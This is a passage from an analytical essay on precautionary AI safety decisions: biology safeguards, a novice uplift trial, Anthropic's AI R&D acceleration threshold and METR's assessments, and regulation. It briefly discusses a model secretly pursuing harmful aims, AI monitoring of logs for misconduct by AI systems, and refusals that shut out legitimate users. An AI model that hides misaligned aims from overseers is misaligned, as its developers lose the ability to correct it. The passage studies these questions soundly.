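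Because of the rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up automated monitoring of users' conversations, and adopted procedures for acting against accounts. The rating also allowed a release, and OpenAI chose to sell the product with these safeguards rather than hold it back until it had better evidence. Whether that was cautious depends on how well the safeguards work if the model really is dangerous. That has to be tested, because a more cautious label on the model does not improve the safeguards.

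*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and called this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies. The argument is persuasive for monitors and refusals, but it would be much less persuasive for a measure that shut thousands of biologists out of a tool they needed.

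### A trial with 153 novices

Both companies were uncertain whether a model that answers biology questions well would help a beginner in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups averaged less than 5 out of 30 on a scale of previous laboratory experience.

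| Result | With AI | Internet only | Chance of so large a gap if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 76% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |

The trial's main result was no significant difference between the groups with and without AI, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could have missed a large effect. A rough calculation from those nine suggests that AI could have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to nearly tripling it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

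*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result for work done on a computer. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and their average score on one coding task from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was long written questions about virology, on which AI users scored 0.534 and the others 0.582. Both studies can be right, because AI can supply an answer but can't do the physical work, and beginners in a laboratory may fail through clumsiness or contamination.

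The laboratory trial weakens the case that mid-2025 models were dangerous when used by beginners, but it does not show that the companies were wrong to add safeguards. Neither company had the results when it decided, and Anthropic's threshold also covers people with science degrees, who might make better use of the same advice. The trial left out other parts of an attack, such as planning it and obtaining materials. It also gives a reason to distrust the test of written plans, since a person can write a much better plan with AI and still fail at the laboratory work.

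### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

A model that helps researchers build its successor could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this. The company reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

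Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

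Anthropic announced its decision in a filing for investors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the wording through three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on the overall pace of its progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

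The statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend. Relying on expectation is also well justified, because a benchmark score arrives after the research that produced it, so a company that waited for the scores would apply its safeguards late. And "expect" is a stricter standard than possibility. Almost anyone in the industry would have agreed years ago that AI could one day double the pace of research, but Anthropic did not declare the threshold met then.

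METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One fault was that the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It conducted about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared five days before the filing that declared the threshold met. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

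| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. This is probably enough to call AI "a substantial cause", but the evidence doesn't settle whether the pace had doubled, because 2 lies well inside the interval.

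Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious about July's models. It called an earlier crossing plausible, though most of the researchers involved leaned against it, and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it while the danger is still small.

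The public also got a simpler account than the evidence supported. In August, Anthropic said that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, and it mattered only because the policy sets a threshold at 2.

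Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted this as a condition of getting any assessment, but thought Congress should see the full version. The secrecy may be justified, but it means that a decision based on expectation rests on forecasts the public can't examine now or check for accuracy later.

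Meeting the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to pause development. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for misconduct by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, more thorough checks on how its models behave, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. If it redacts important parts of a public risk report, it must show each section of the private version to at least one outside reviewer, though different sections may go to different reviewers. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or knows that they all have strong safety measures, but it says it would strongly consider a pause in others.

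### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

Anthropic mostly states its overall judgements in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that a model secretly pursues harmful aims across many situations, is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5 percent and 60 percent would put the risk of catastrophic harm at up to 2 percent. A reader who takes them to mean 0.5 percent and 75 percent would put it at about 0.1 percent. A safeguard could be worth adopting at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

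Other researchers have tried to estimate the risk. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted strong AI safeguards and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but a model did so within months.

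These estimates compare the risk with and without a measure, which a single p(doom) does not. Anthropic's chief executive makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the chance of disaster depends on what developers do and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If we value each life at $1 million, as in the earlier example, cutting the yearly risk from 1.5 to 0.4 percent is worth at least $1.1 billion a year. That benefit could justify a good deal of computing and some wrongly refused questions, even if the experts had exaggerated the effect tenfold.

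The experts may well have exaggerated the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. They assumed that skill on a written test turns into help for attackers, and Hong and colleagues found little sign of that among novices. They were also forecasting something for which there is hardly any record.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyber attacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and AI systems playing the part of experts supplied the estimates. The models indicated that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets. The results depend on judgements about each step, as with the event trees for nuclear terrorism, but cyber attacks leave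 more data, so investigators can compare some of these judgements with real incidents.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably anticipate, and "material" presumably excludes trivial ones. The law specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but they choose its thresholds.

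New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The word "unreasonable" suggests weighing the risk against the benefits of release, though again without a numerical threshold. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly follows California's approach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a numerical probability. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and to release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they have set out and justified. But they may give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely". A developer can therefore comply with all three regimes without giving a percentage, and under each it has considerable freedom to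 decide what is too dangerous. Anthropic states in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" there in the ordinary sense and addresses definitions like California's in separate documents.

### Caution, or a licence for the party that sets the test

The companies' actions in the biology decisions look like reasonable caution. They accepted some expense and annoyed some users to reduce a danger that could kill a great many people, and they could have removed the safeguards later. This is close to Hansson's case of the visitor with the pistol, except that the precaution here has some minor drawbacks. Anthropic also treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently, which shows that its decision depended on evidence. That was not clearly true of Cheney's one percent rule.

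The less favourable reading is based on Anthropic's power, since the company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and could change the rule. A border authority with that much control is tempted to find too much danger, because other people undergo the searches, whereas an AI company is tempted to find too little, because finding a danger makes its own product slower and more expensive. We should therefore worry more about self-set tests when a company declares a model safe than when it adds a safeguard. METR made this kind of complaint about the August report, saying that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

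A company can still gain from announcing a danger. Strict safeguards can reassure customers, and a warning that AI may soon improve itself is a sign to investors that the technology is powerful. Companies selling shares also have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk they can think of. These motives make the November statement a poor substitute for the missing forecasts, though they don't make it false.

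On balance, the Opus 4 decision is better read as caution. ChatGPT Agent is harder to judge, because OpenAI's sentence would fit almost any level of risk short of certainty. The November decision is not a clear case of caution, because Anthropic had a forecast to support it. It has not been used to justify anything drastic either, since Anthropic has so far committed itself mainly to monitoring and research. If a company used an unpublished forecast to justify a burdensome restriction on others, such as a ban on competitors' models, the same lack of evidence would be a much more serious fault.

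### What would lower a safeguard

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, it said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. There is no sign that it removed or adjusted them. More capable models soon replaced Opus 4, which made it less important to settle whether Opus 4 was below the threshold. The protections have since become permanent, as Anthropic's current policy commits it to maintaining or improving them.

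Anthropic has relaxed requirements by rewriting its rules. In 2024 it decided that an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level it had first considered, would not require ASL-3 safeguards after all. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and that few employees could steal the model. On 8 July 2026 it specified that the research threshold would not be met if AI were merely preventing a slowdown, however large its contribution. There is an argument for each change, and the company published them all. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current three weeks after the company said it had met the threshold (Anthropic, 2026).

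With better evidence, AI developers could relax a safeguard without changing the rules. Anthropic or OpenAI could say in advance how much help to novices would be too much, then run a trial large enough to detect it. Researchers would need about 630 participants, four times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, to have a good chance of noticing if AI doubled that trial's 6.6 percent completion rate. They would also need to work quickly, because a reassuring result about an old model is weak grounds for removing the safeguards from a new one. That trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February, after the companies had released newer models.
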